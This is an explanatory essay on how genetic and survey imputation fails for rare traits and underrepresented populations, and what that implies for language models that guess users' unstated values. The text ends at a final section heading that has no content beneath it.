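# Imputation failures and what they imply for models that guess unstated human values

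## How gaps in data are filled from context

Imputation means filling in missing data with guesses based on observed data. Geneticists impute DNA variants that their equipment did not measure. Statistical agencies impute the income of people who answered a survey but skipped the income question. Language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, do something similar when they act on what a user probably wants but has not said. Decades of work in genetics and statistics have shown that many imputation failures affect people and traits that are uncommon or sparsely recorded. If language models fail in the same way when they guess people's values, their writing and recommendations could leave out minority values without anyone intending it.

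Such guesses can succeed because data are repetitive. Stef van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018) gives the example of a disability survey in which a respondent reports that he can walk but leaves blank whether he can get up from a chair. People who can walk can nearly always do that too, so "yes" is right with a probability of perhaps 0.99. In another of the book's examples, a growth study lacks a person's height and records only that she is a woman, which narrows the range of plausible heights only a little. Redundant context here means observed information that is correlated with the missing value and so helps to predict it. The disability survey record has far more of it than the growth study record.

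### Copying a DNA variant from a reference panel

Genetics offers a clear example. Chromosomes pass from parent to child in long pieces, so variants that sit close together tend to be inherited together, in runs called haplotypes. Even people who seem unrelated share short haplotypes from distant ancestors. *Genotype Imputation* (Li, Willer and colleagues, 2009) explains how researchers use this sharing to infer variants they haven't measured. Studies at the time measured between 100,000 and a million of the more than ten million common variants in each person. Software filled in the rest by looking for stretches that the person shared with a reference panel, a set of chromosomes already recorded in much finer detail.

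Suppose a panel holds four haplotypes recorded at six sites, and a cheaper test has read a new person's chromosome at every site except the fifth. (People carry two copies of each chromosome; the example follows one of them.)

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haplotype 1 | G | C | A | T | A | C |
| Haplotype 2 | A | T | G | C | G | T |
| Haplotype 3 | A | C | G | T | A | C |
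| Haplotype 4 | G | T | A | T | A | T |
| New chromosome | G | C | A | C | ? | T |

No haplotype in the panel matches the new chromosome along its whole length. Haplotype 1 matches it at sites 1 to 3 but not at sites 4 and 6, while haplotype 2 matches it at sites 4 and 6 but not at sites 1 to 3. The chromosome therefore probably consists of haplotype 1 on the left and haplotype 2 on the right, joined between sites 3 and 4. Haplotype 2 carries G at site 5, so the software fills in G.

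*Modeling Linkage Disequilibrium and Identifying Recombination Hotspots Using Single-Nucleotide Polymorphism Data* (Li and Stephens, 2003) turned this reading into a probability model. Li and Stephens developed the model to estimate how often chromosomes break and recombine, but it became the basis of most imputation software. It treats each new chromosome as an "imperfect mosaic" copied from those already seen. At each site, the copying either continues from the same haplotype or switches to another, and the variant is copied correctly or with an error. The source haplotype at each site can't be observed, so the calculation sums over every possible mosaic, weighting each by its probability.

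*An average-case sublinear forward algorithm for the haploid Li and Stephens model* gives the rules compactly. With *k* haplotypes in the panel, the process jumps to any particular other haplotype with probability ρ and stays where it is with probability 1 − (*k* − 1)ρ. It miscopies a site with probability μ. Take ρ = 0.02 and μ = 0.01 for the toy panel, which makes the probability of staying 0.94. The mosaic just described needs one switch and no errors, while copying haplotype 1 from end to end needs no switch and two errors. The mosaic is therefore more probable by a factor of

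(0.02 / 0.94) × (0.99 / 0.01)² ≈ 209.

Summed over all mosaics, the probability that haplotype 2 is the source at site 5 is about 0.92, and so is the probability of G. Most of the remaining probability goes to haplotype 4, which agrees at site 6 but carries A at site 5.

Only one of the four panel haplotypes has a G at that site, so a guess that ignored the neighbouring sites would be A. Using the neighbouring sites changes the guess to G. When they carry no information, the guess moves back towards whatever is common in the panel, which is why rare variants are so hard to impute. Li and Stephens built this tendency into the model by making a new chromosome more likely to match a type seen many times than one seen rarely.

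The method works very well for common variants. Li and colleagues hid 5 per cent of the genotypes in a region linked to an eye disease, and the software restored more than 99 per cent of them correctly. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *GenoBERT* that the squared correlation between imputed and actual values exceeds 0.95 for variants whose less common version is found on more than 5 per cent of chromosomes, provided the panel is large and matches the ancestry of the people studied. Panels have grown much larger, and the one that Wienbrandt, Prieß and colleagues (2026) describe in *A haplotype reference panel constructed from 490,319 UK Biobank genomes* covers more than 361 million variants.

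GenoBERT does not use a reference panel. It is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and it learns by predicting hidden variants from the rest of a 128-variant stretch, much as some language models learn by predicting hidden words. With up to a quarter of the variants missing, it reached a squared correlation of about 0.98.

### Borrowing an answer from a similar respondent

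Survey statisticians also fill gaps by copying, using a method called hot deck imputation. When a respondent (the recipient) leaves a question blank, they fill in the answer given by a similar respondent (the donor). The "deck" was a stack of punch cards, and it was "hot" because the machine was still processing it. *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non-response* (Andridge and Little, 2010) describes how the US Census Bureau uses this method for missing earnings in its Current Population Survey. The Bureau sorts respondents into cells by age, sex, race, employment status and line of work, and takes donors from the recipient's own cell.

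Matching on more traits leaves fewer people in each cell. One version of the earnings procedure used seven traits and so had 11,520 cells, some of which contained non-respondents but no donors. The usual remedy is to drop a trait or make it coarser until a donor is found, so a person with an unusual combination of traits tends to get a donor who resembles her less. A hot deck can only fill a gap with an answer that some donor gave. Andridge and Little count this as an advantage because every fill is at least a real answer, but it also means that the method can't supply views missing from the donor pool.

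A borrowed answer looks just like a genuine one once it is in the file, and anyone who analyses the file will treat a guess as a fact. Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1987, deals with this by filling each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values. The analyst runs the same analysis on each completed file and pools the results. Say that five completed files put support for some policy at 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 per cent. The pooled estimate is 42. Rubin's rule for its variance is

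*T* = *Ū* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*,

where *Ū* is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the files, *B* is the variance between the files' estimates and *m* is the number of files. If *Ū* is 4, the standard error from sampling alone is 2 points. *B* is 2.5 here, so *T* is 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7, and the standard error rises to about 2.6 points. For the respondent who can walk, the fills would barely differ from file to file. For the woman of unknown height they would differ a lot, and the pooled result would show it.

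### Why the value is missing

All these methods depend on why the data are missing. In 1976 Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds, which van Buuren's textbook illustrates with a weighing scale. If the batteries die and some weights go unrecorded, the data are missing completely at random (MCAR), because every value had the same chance of being lost. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, but somebody noted the surface each time, the weights are missing at random (MAR). This name is misleading, because it means that whether a value is missing depends only on things that were observed. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random (MNAR), because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. Opinion survey data are MNAR when people with weaker opinions answer less often.

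Under MCAR and MAR, the observed data are enough for sound conclusions. Under MNAR, the observed answers are a skewed sample, and an imputation method that learns from them reproduces the skew, usually with no sign in the data that anything is wrong. Analysts often assume MAR. In *Sex-dependent predictors of binge drinking among males and females in North Dakota*, a 2026 health study, 16 per cent of respondents had not given their income. The analysts filled the gaps with incomes reported by respondents matched on education, age, race, drinking habits and county median income. They had to assume that, within each matched group, whether someone reported their income was a matter of chance. If the richest members of each group withheld their income more often, the imputed incomes are too low.

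### Guessing well and keeping the data true

The method that fills in the most missing answers correctly can still misrepresent the group, so for many purposes individual accuracy is the wrong test. Suppose 100 people skipped a yes-or-no question, 70 would have said yes and 30 no, and nothing on record tells them apart. Filling in "yes" for everyone gets 70 answers right. Drawing each answer at random, with a 70 per cent chance of "yes", gets only about 58 right (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Yet the random draws roughly reproduce the true split, while filling in "yes" for everyone makes the group look unanimous.

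In a simulation in van Buuren's textbook, filling each gap with the single best prediction gave a typical error of 0.725, compared with 1.025 for random draws. But the more accurate method distorted the relationship between the variables and understated the uncertainty. Andridge and Little accordingly say the aim of survey imputation is to produce plausible values that support conclusions about a population, rather than to predict each missing answer as accurately as possible.

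*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models and statistical methods can fill in missing survey answers while preserving the true relationship between an opinion and political ideology. The researchers took samples of 500 respondents from US opinion surveys and hid half the answers to one question at a time. A sound method's 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true figure about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals from a standard form of multiple imputation did so when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR) or depending only on observed data (MAR), but the rate fell to 88 per cent when missingness depended on unobserved data (MNAR). The rate was 60 to 78 per cent for language models given only the respondent's other recorded traits, and 88 to 91 per cent for the best model when given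 100 similar respondents' answers as examples.

Choosing a method by its accuracy score would have meant choosing the wrong one. When data were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR), the statistical technique MICE Forest matched individual answers best, but its intervals contained the true figure only 80 to 85 per cent of the time. When data were missing not at random (MNAR), a method's accuracy rank was almost unrelated to how closely it matched the true relationship. Holtdirk and colleagues tested open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, so larger models may well close some of the gap. How far the two tests disagree also depends on the model. Across 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy was a poor guide to how well each prompt preserved the true relationship, although the two did track each other for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

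### From missing data to unstated preferences

The parallel with AI assistants starts from an unstated preference, something a person wants or values but has not told the model.

| | Genotype imputation | Survey imputation | Preference inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Unmeasured variant | Skipped question | Unstated preference |
| Context | Neighbouring variants | Other answers and traits | The conversation or user profile |
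| Reference data | Panel of haplotypes | Other respondents | Training text and people's ratings of answers |
| Fill | Copied variant | Borrowed or drawn answer | The assumption the model acts on |

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, limits the comparison to factual questions. On this account, a language model that answers from incomplete text implicitly fills in the missing text. The filling and the answering happen in one pass, so there is no separate filled-in value to inspect or flag, as there would be in a survey file.

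Van Buuren tested whether a model's uncertainty grows, as it should, when information disappears. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions about 400 short passages, ten times each, as van Buuren cut progressively more of the text. Given a passage about American football and asked what AFC stands for, the model correctly answered American Football Conference. Without the passage, it answered Asian Football Confederation every time. About a tenth of the questions produced this pattern, with the same wrong answer every time. The model's answers did vary more on average as text disappeared. But among the questions where the passage mattered most, accuracy fell to 5 per cent while the most frequent answer still made up 52 per cent of the samples. This was an older model answering questions with one correct answer, so the study is only indirect evidence about guessing human values.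 Still, a model guessing preferences could fail as it did in the AFC case, by falling back on one familiar reading when the telling context is missing and giving it without any sign of doubt.

Erasure is the loss, through gap-filling, of one person's value, a group's difference from others, or part of the population's range. The 100 people from before can show how these losses occur separately. They can be divided into two groups of 50, with 5 people who would say no in one group and 25 in the other.

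Filling in "yes" for everyone gives the wrong answer to the 30 people who would have said no, makes the groups look identical, and removes "no" from the population. Random draws at the overall rate of 30 per cent keep about 30 noes in total, but they put about 15 in each group, which removes the difference between the groups. They also assign a no to only about 9 of the 30 people who would have said it. Draws at each group's own rate restore the difference between the groups but still give about 17 of the 30 the wrong answer. "No" is a minority value here, meaning that fewer than half of the people concerned hold it. For a rare value, held by about one person in a hundred or fewer, random draws at the overall rate would give the right answer to no more than about one in a hundred of its holders.

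A survey analyst can accept wrong answers for individuals as long as the totals and relationships are accurate. An assistant is usually serving one person, for whom a random draw from other people's preferences is not much better than the most common one. Because it also serves many other people, habitually making the same guess can remove a value from the population, even if the harm to each person is small.

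## Rare traits that common context cannot reveal

A rare trait can vanish from filled-in data even when the context is rich and the software works as intended. This is partly because two traits can't be strongly correlated when far more people have one than the other. Knowing that someone has the common trait is therefore only weak evidence that they have the rare one.

### The ceiling on the correlation

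Suppose that a share *p* of people belong to some group and a smaller share *q* hold some value, with *p* at most one half. Let *x* be the share who belong to the group and also hold the value. If the two were unrelated, *x* would equal *pq*. The squared correlation measures how far *x* departs from that:

r² = (*x* − *pq*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

The overlap *x* can't exceed *q*, because there are no more holders than that. Setting *x* = *q* turns the top line into *q*²(1 − *p*)², and cancelling gives the ceiling:

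r² ≤ *q*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *q*)].

If every holder is outside the group, the correlation is negative, but r² is no higher as long as *p* is at most one half. Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg (2013), in *Windfalls and pitfalls*, give the same ceiling for pairs of genetic variants and warn against assuming that r² can always reach 1. For variants with frequencies of 1/3 and 1/51, r² can't exceed 1/25.

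Now take a value that 1 per cent of people hold, and suppose that every holder belongs to a group that makes up 20 per cent of the population. The ceiling is (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.99), or about 0.04. In a town of 1,000 people, 10 hold the value and 200 belong to the group. Learning that someone is a member raises the chance that they hold the value from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The ceiling rises as the group shrinks towards the size of the value's following:

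| Group's share of the population | Highest possible r² | Chance that a member holds the value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 20% |
| 2% | 0.49 | 50% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 100% |

These figures are best cases. If only six of the ten holders belonged to the 20 per cent group, r² would drop to 0.01 and a group member's chance of having the trait would drop to 3 per cent.

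Genetic variants often come close to the best case. A new mutation arises on one chromosome and passes to later generations with the variants near it. *Synthetic Associations Created by Rare Variants Do Not Explain Most GWAS Results* explains that a rare version of a variant therefore usually occurs alongside just one version of any nearby variant, until recombination separates them.

Even so, common variants can be poor guides to rare ones. In *Capability of common SNPs to tag rare variants*, Sun, Namkung and colleagues (2011) studied 627 people from seven populations. They picked five rare variants at a time from a stretch of a million DNA letters and used all the common variants in the stretch to predict how many rare versions each person carried. Across the whole sample, the common variants accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that number, no more than after the researchers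 shuffled the data. Within single populations, the figure ranged from 6 to 24 per cent.

### High accuracy that finds nobody

In the town of 1,000, guessing "no" for everyone is 99 per cent accurate but misses all ten people with the trait. Guessing "yes" for every member of the 20 per cent group finds all ten but is wrong about 190 other people, so accuracy falls to 81 per cent. A method chosen for its accuracy would ignore group membership, because "no" is still the most likely answer for each member.

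Geneticists have the same trouble with rare variants. Ramnarine, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *When Does Choice of Accuracy Measure Alter Imputation Accuracy Assessments?*, recommend a score that corrects for lucky agreement:

(*P*ₒ − *P*꜀) / (1 − *P*꜀),

where *P*ₒ is the share of guesses that are right and *P*꜀ is the share that would be right by chance, given how often each answer occurs and how often the method guesses it. Guessing "no" for the whole town scores exactly 0. Guessing "yes" for the group scores about 0.08, which is poor but at least better than nothing.

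Ramnarine and colleagues hid known variants in 246 African-ancestry genomes and imputed them. Most variants, rare or common, looked well imputed by the share of correct guesses, but the rare ones scored much lower after correcting for chance agreement. Even this was an easy test, because the reference panel included the same 246 people. Wienbrandt and colleagues also caution that small average errors for rare variants partly reflect how few people carry them.

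Squared correlation is less misleading, because a guess that never varies can't be correlated with anything. Researchers who know the actual values can compute the true r² between the actual and imputed values. Otherwise they rely on Rsq, the imputation software's estimate of its accuracy. Rsq compares how much the imputed values vary between people with how much they should vary, given how common the variant is. If the software gives everyone nearly the same value, Rsq is close to zero.

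### Combinations as rare as the trait

The ceiling applies to one piece of context at a time, and a combination of common traits can be as rare as the value. Suppose all ten holders in the town share three traits, each of which 200 people have, and the traits are unrelated among the other 990 people. About 46 people then have any given two of the traits, and about 17 have all three. Ten of those 17 hold the value, so a person with all three traits has a 59 per cent chance of holding it, compared with 1 per cent across the town. The r² between the combination and the value is 0.58.

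A method must account for the combination of traits to benefit from it. An ordinary regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each trait, reaches an r² of only 0.11 in this example. Sun and colleagues used this kind of regression, which may be one reason they found so little.

Haplotype matching looks for combinations of variants. A long haplotype is a particular sequence of many common variants, and few people may share it. Edge and colleagues point out that the longer the match between two chromosomes, the less likely it is to have arisen through separate mutations. A long match therefore suggests shared descent, so the software can copy even a rare variant if someone in the panel carries it.

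The largest gains came from panels big enough to include such carriers. The US programme TOPMed (Trans-Omics for Precision Medicine) sequences the genomes of people in studies of heart, lung, blood and sleep disorders. *Sequencing of 53,831 diverse genomes from the NHLBI TOPMed Program* (Taliun, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel built from 97,256 people. In African-ancestry genomes, for variants whose less common version appears on one in 1,000 chromosomes (a minor allele frequency of 0.001), average r² rose from about 0.17 with earlier panels to 0.96. Gains were similar for other ancestries, except South Asian.

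The lowest frequency at which imputation was useful, with r² above 0.3, fell to about 0.002 to 0.003 per cent for people of European or African ancestry. A variant with that frequency throughout the panel would appear in it only four to six times. An r² of 0.3 is a lenient threshold, though, because it leaves 70 per cent of the variation unexplained.

Kowalski, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Use of >100,000 NHLBI Trans-Omics for Precision Medicine (TOPMed) Consortium whole genome …*, show that imputation depends heavily on the reference panel. They removed 3,082 African American participants from an earlier TOPMed panel and imputed their genomes from the remaining people. Some 8.7 million of the variants they assessed occurred only once among those participants. The software imputed 72 per cent of these well, with an average true r² of 0.92. But the panel held about 29 copies of each on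 average, so these variants were rare in the study but not very rare in the reference data. They did not assess variants with five or fewer copies in the full panel.

### Variants that imputation misses altogether

Taliun and colleagues estimate that their panel can recover 89 per cent of the rare variants (those with a frequency below 0.5 per cent) in an average African-ancestry genome. In the first 53,831 genomes they sequenced, 46 per cent of the distinct variants appeared in only one person, but such variants made up only 0.1 per cent of those in a typical genome. Imputation can therefore recover most of one person's rare variants and still miss a large share of the distinct variants in the population.

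Taliun and colleagues measured how many variants imputation missed in the UK Biobank, a British health study of about half a million people. They compared the imputed variants with those found by sequencing the protein-coding DNA of 49,819 participants. Imputation found 85 per cent of the variants with a frequency above 0.05 per cent, but only 53 per cent of the rarer ones, even though the count excluded variants seen just once.

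In *Boosting the Power of Rare Variant Association Studies by Imputation*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger check using the whole genomes of 150,119 UK Biobank participants. They grouped variants by the number of copies observed, and people by whether they described themselves as White, Asian or African. Their main measure was Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association between imputed and sequenced variants to 1 for a perfect one. With the TOPMed panel, V exceeded 0.60 in all three groups even for variants with five copies or fewer, and averaged above 0.75 across all copy counts. The African group had fewer than 1,000 people, so the results can't show which group imputation works best for.

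Those agreement scores leave out every variant that the software failed to impute, because a comparison needs the variant in both datasets. Dai and colleagues also discarded variants with an Rsq of 0.3 or less. They report separately that imputation captured only 22.2 per cent of the single-letter variants that sequencing found. If each missed variant counted as zero, the average agreement across all the sequenced variants could not exceed 0.22, even if the software imputed the rest perfectly.

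Coverage depended heavily on the number of copies. Imputation recovered about 65 per cent of the variants with 11 to 20 copies. Among variants with five copies or fewer, it produced 8.5 million with an Rsq of at least 0.8, while sequencing found 422 million. That is about 2 per cent, although the paper's text gives the figure as 20 per cent.

These losses affected what researchers could discover. When Dai and colleagues looked for rare variants linked to 30 biochemical markers, they found an average of 2,479 per marker in the sequenced data and 661 in the TOPMed-imputed data. For a typical marker, a third of the links found in the imputed data were not significant in the sequenced data.

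Results can be even worse for the variants that researchers most want. *Rare coding variants from ADSP R5 whole-genome sequencing implicate novel genes* lists 9,396 rare variants that its analysis singled out for their possible role in Alzheimer's disease. In a separate group of 22,846 people, the TOPMed panel could impute only 1,612 of these variants, and a panel built from Alzheimer's research genomes could impute 2,374. For the variants that both panels imputed, the median r² was 0.16 with TOPMed and 0.24 with the specialised panel.

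Newer panels can impute rarer variants. Ivankovic, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *A 515,579-Genome Reference Panel Improves Rare-Variant Imputation Across Multiple Underrepresented Populations*, report a true r² above 0.8 for variants with frequencies as low as 0.002 per cent in people of European ancestry and 0.006 per cent in people of African ancestry in the United States. But Wienbrandt and colleagues' UK Biobank panel excludes any variant with fewer than four copies, so it can't impute those variants for anyone. Its average Rsq is far below 0.6 for variants with a frequency below 0.01 per cent.

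### Rare values and detailed records

The ceiling applies to human values as well as to DNA. For example, few people refuse blood transfusions on principle. Knowing that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness helps much more to predict a refusal than knowing only that she is Christian, because Jehovah's Witnesses are a small group whose teaching forbids transfusions, while Christians are a very large group. Age, sex and nationality are broad labels, more like "Christian". A model given only one such label can't identify who holds a rare value, however much it has learned about the group.

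A detailed record might reveal a rare trait. Suppose a user has asked an AI assistant for egg-free recipes, wines made without fish products and shoes without leather. Many people make one of these requests, but few make all three, and those few are much more likely than most to object to gelatine in a medicine capsule. An assistant that noticed the combination could mention the gelatine before the user took the medicine.

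To learn what a person wants from their medicines, the model would need training data in which people with similar records also said what they wanted. Adding detail to a record can make it unique without revealing what its owner wants. A genetic panel records each chromosome in fine detail, but much of the text that models learn from preserves little of what any one person thinks, and nothing like shared ancestry guarantees that people with similar records hold the same rare value.

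Ordinary tests could easily miss the failure. If 1 per cent of users objected to gelatine, a model that assumed nobody did would be right for 99 per cent of them. A test limited to preferences that the model sometimes guesses would also miss it, just as Dai and colleagues' agreement scores leave out the variants that were never imputed.

Adding details about a person also makes matches harder to find. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, so even a very large set of records may contain nobody who matches her on all of them. The model then has to rely on people who resemble her less, as hot-deck imputation does when a cell has no donors. Most of those people will probably not share her rare value.

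## Populations missing from the reference data

Imputation can also miss a common variant if the people who carry it are missing from the reference data. The software then gives the new person the variant carried by the people in the data who look most similar.

### Copying from the wrong population

In the toy panel of four haplotypes, the software gave the new chromosome a G at site 5, with a probability of about 0.92, because only haplotype 2 shares its C at site 4 and T at site 6. Now suppose the chromosome comes from a population outside the panel, where chromosomes with that C and T nearly always carry A between them. The measured letters are the same, so the software still gives G with a probability of about 0.92, but that figure is accurate only if the person's ancestors resembled the panel's.

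The same person might carry a variant at a seventh site, where all four panel haplotypes are identical. Panels list only the sites where their members differ, so the output would not include this site. Even if a quarter of her population carried the variant, it would be missing from the imputed data.

Researchers have linked a variant in the gene *CREBRF* to body mass index and type 2 diabetes. According to Dinh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analysis of over 8,000 individuals from Hawai‘i and Samoa for genetic associations*, its frequency is roughly 9 to 26 per cent in Pacific Islander populations and below 0.02 per cent elsewhere. Researchers previously could not impute the variant, but with the latest release of TOPMed, the large US panel, they can impute it in Native Hawaiians and Samoans with an Rsq above 0.99. TOPMed had sequenced 1,284 of the Samoans in the study, and their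 genomes probably made this possible.

Errors can also lean towards what is already common. In data from Thai dengue patients, *Validation of genotype imputation in Southeast Asian populations* found that imputation lowered the frequency of the less common version at most imputed sites. The effect was stronger for less common variants.

### Accuracy in 123 populations

Cahoon, Rui and colleagues (2024), in *Imputation Accuracy Across Global Human Populations*, measured how much imputation accuracy varies around the world. They gathered data on more than 43,000 people in 123 populations from 23 earlier publications and imputed the data with TOPMed. The original studies differed in size and in the number of variants measured, and both affect the results. So for each population, the researchers drew a control group of the same size from British people of European ancestry and used only the markers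 measured in that population. Some of those markers were missing from the British data, which would tend to make the gap in accuracy between the population and its controls look smaller than it is.

For variants with a frequency of 1 to 5 per cent, the averages included these:

| Population | People | Mean Rsq |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabian | 1,061 | 0.79 |
| Vietnamese | 1,264 | 0.78 |
| Thai | 2,435 | 0.76 |
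| Papua New Guinean | 776 | 0.62 |
| Matched European controls | Same as each population | 0.90–0.93 |

The squared correlation is roughly the fraction of a study's sample size that remains effective after imputation. If 0.62 were the true r², imputed data on 1,000 Papua New Guineans would be about as useful for detecting a link with a disease as exact data on 620. The real loss is probably larger, because Rsq overstated accuracy more for non-Europeans wherever Cahoon and colleagues could check it. Variants with a frequency above 5 per cent showed a similar but milder pattern.

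Accuracy generally fell as genetic distance from Europeans grew, except in African and Latin American populations. Many African populations are genetically far from Europeans, yet their Rsq was close to that of the controls. The exception arose because TOPMed recruited many people with African or Latin American ancestry. Taliun and colleagues classified 24,267 people in the panel as African and 17,085 as admixed American (mostly Latinos of mixed ancestry), but only 1,184 as East Asian. Their totals imply that just 644 were South Asian.

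South Africans still had a mean Rsq 0.28 below that of their controls, even for variants with frequencies above 5 per cent. Cahoon and colleagues point out that the African ancestry of African Americans is mainly West African, so the panel is of little use for people from southern Africa. Rsq was also about 0.1 lower for Native Hawaiians with more Polynesian ancestry than for Native Hawaiians in general. A panel can therefore include thousands of people under a broad label but very few who resemble a particular person in that group.

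### Does size or match matter more?

In *A diverse ancestrally-matched reference panel increases genotype imputation accuracy*, Mauleekoonphairoj, Tongsima and colleagues (2023) compared four reference panels on the same 412 Thai people, whose genomes they had also sequenced. Concordance here is the share of imputed genotypes that matched the sequencing.

| Panel | Genomes | Median concordance | True r² for variants below 1% |
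|---|---|---|---|
| GenomeAsia | 1,739 | 0.974 | 0.275 |
| 1000 Genomes | 2,504 | 0.964 | 0.228 |
| TOPMed | 97,256 | 0.945 | 0.200 |
| Haplotype Reference Consortium | 32,488 | 0.931 | 0.184 |

The smallest panel was the most accurate, even though it contained only two Thai genomes. The rest came from more than 200 populations across Asia, and neighbouring peoples evidently supplied most of the useful haplotypes. TOPMed was more accurate for Thais with Han Chinese ancestry, probably because it has few East Asian members and many of them are Han Chinese.

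TOPMed's larger size still had a benefit. The panel imputed 7.0 million variants with an Rsq above 0.8, compared with 5.1 million for GenomeAsia. The gap in accuracy was smaller among these variants, with medians of 0.974 for TOPMed and 0.987 for GenomeAsia. A researcher who wanted as many usable variants as possible could reasonably have chosen TOPMed.

The match between a reference panel and the people being imputed matters most for rare variants. *How local reference panels improve imputation in French populations* explains that rare variants are often young, so only people from the area where they arose are likely to carry them. In *A reference panel for linkage disequilibrium and genotype imputation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of 2,680 people from across India. It imputed 61.8 million variants with a frequency of 1 per cent or less, while TOPMed imputed 21.9 million.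 For variants that both panels could impute, except those seen only once, the Indian panel's correlation with the true genotypes was on average 38 per cent higher than TOPMed's.

These panels differ in more than size and ancestry, so comparing them can't show the effect of adding unrelated people. Shi, Tanikawa and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Genotype imputation accuracy and the quality metrics of the minor ancestry*. They imputed 100 Europeans from a panel of 403 other Europeans, then added East Asian genomes in stages until the panel was ten times as large and 90 per cent East Asian. For variants with frequencies above 5 per cent, the squared correlation with the actual genotypes fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.829, while Rsq rose from 0.797 to 0.844. With the larger panel, the software estimated that copying switches between haplotypes less often, which made it assign higher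 probabilities to the imputed genotypes.

Europeans were the minority in this experiment, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the populations that reference panels usually lack. The extra genomes did little harm, but they didn't help the underrepresented people.

### Combining panels

Combining a large panel with a local one did not consistently improve imputation when Cahoon and colleagues tried it with TOPMed and 1,496 genomes from Taiwan. They used meta-imputation, which imputes each person separately from each panel and averages the results, giving more weight to the panel that better predicts variants already measured. For variants with frequencies of 1 to 5 per cent, mean Rsq went from 0.76 with TOPMed alone to 0.75 with both panels in 2,493 Pakistanis, from 0.68 to 0.64 in Filipinos, and from 0.73 to 0.74 in Taiwanese people. The Taiwanese panel alone did worse than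 TOPMed even for Taiwanese people.

That is the best evidence here that a close match can't make up for a very small panel, but it rests on Rsq. Shi and colleagues found that Rsq overstated TOPMed's accuracy for Japanese people, so the comparison may have favoured TOPMed. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A population-specific genomic reference panel for Taiwan*, checked imputed variants against sequenced genomes and found the opposite. Their panel, built from 2,561 genomes collected in Taiwan, was more accurate than TOPMed, especially for rare variants. But it was also larger than the earlier Taiwanese panel, and they tested it on only 55 people.

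Researchers can also merge the genomes themselves into a single panel. *Sequencing whole genomes of the West Javanese population in Indonesia* reports that adding West Javanese genomes to an East Asian panel raised r² from 0.85 to 0.90 in a test on ten West Javanese people. *Imputation Performance in Latin American Populations* (2022) reports that adding 134 Native American genomes to the 1000 Genomes panel improved accuracy for rare variants in Mexicans but not in Peruvians, who had more Native American ancestry. Of the 134 added genomes, 103 came from Indigenous groups in Mexico.

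The same study used simulations to estimate that at least 3,000 Native American genomes would be needed to impute Native American stretches of DNA as accurately as European ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers had no realistic model of Native American history and used simulated East Asian ancestry as a stand-in.

### What disease research loses

Researchers usually discard variants with a low Rsq before looking for links with disease. Poorly imputed populations therefore lose more variants, and the ones that remain contain more mistakes. In *Filling in genomic blanks for disease studies works better for some groups* (Lewis, 2024), Charleston Chiang, the senior researcher on the 123-population study, described the result as data "with more errors and more holes".

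The Thai study shows both problems. Its participants came from a study of Brugada syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Sequencing revealed three genetic signals associated with the disorder. Imputation with GenomeAsia recovered all three, but imputation with each of the other panels, including TOPMed, missed the same one. That signal had only just reached significance in the sequenced data, so a small loss of accuracy was enough to hide it.

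Rare variants in the gene *SCN5A* can cause Brugada syndrome, and TOPMed imputed six of them in the Thai participants. Sequencing showed that all six were false, as were the one or two that each of the other panels imputed. A more closely matched panel did not solve this problem. Anyone who relied on the imputed data could have told healthy people that they carried a dangerous variant.

*The seeds of tomorrow* (Ashenafi and Karasik, 2026) gives another example of missed discoveries. Researchers using a Japanese reference panel found genetic links to uric acid and cholesterol levels that had not reached significance with TOPMed.

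### Newer panels

The gap has narrowed since Cahoon and colleagues' study. Ivankovic and colleagues report that their panel of 515,579 genomes is more accurate than TOPMed for every ancestry group except Africans. The Broad Institute, which runs the imputation service, gives the panel's ancestry make-up, shown here beside that of the TOPMed panel of 97,256 people. The comparison is approximate because the two projects classified ancestry differently.

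| Ancestry | TOPMed | Newer panel |
|---|---|---|
| European | 47,159 | 254,416 |
| African or African American | 24,267 | 101,982 |
| Admixed American | 17,085 | 90,553 |
| East Asian | 1,184 | 13,226 |
| South Asian | 644 | 9,710 |
| Middle Eastern and North African | No separate figure | 1,065 |

The newer panel has about four times as many people in the African category, yet TOPMed remains more accurate for Africans. The Broad Institute attributes this to the newer panel's participants living in the United States, while TOPMed includes more people from Africa itself. The institute's early test used only four African samples, but the result fits what Cahoon and colleagues found in South Africa.

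The number of local panels is growing too. Ashenafi and Karasik mention one built from 1,011 Vietnamese people, which imputed Vietnamese genomes better than the 1000 Genomes panel did. They also describe a panel of more than 11,000 people from across Asia, which was more accurate than TOPMed for most of the Asian populations tested. However, over 80 per cent of its members came from China and Singapore, and Ashenafi and Karasik list Nepal, Bhutan and Myanmar among the places that existing panels barely cover or leave out.

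### Whose values are in the reference data

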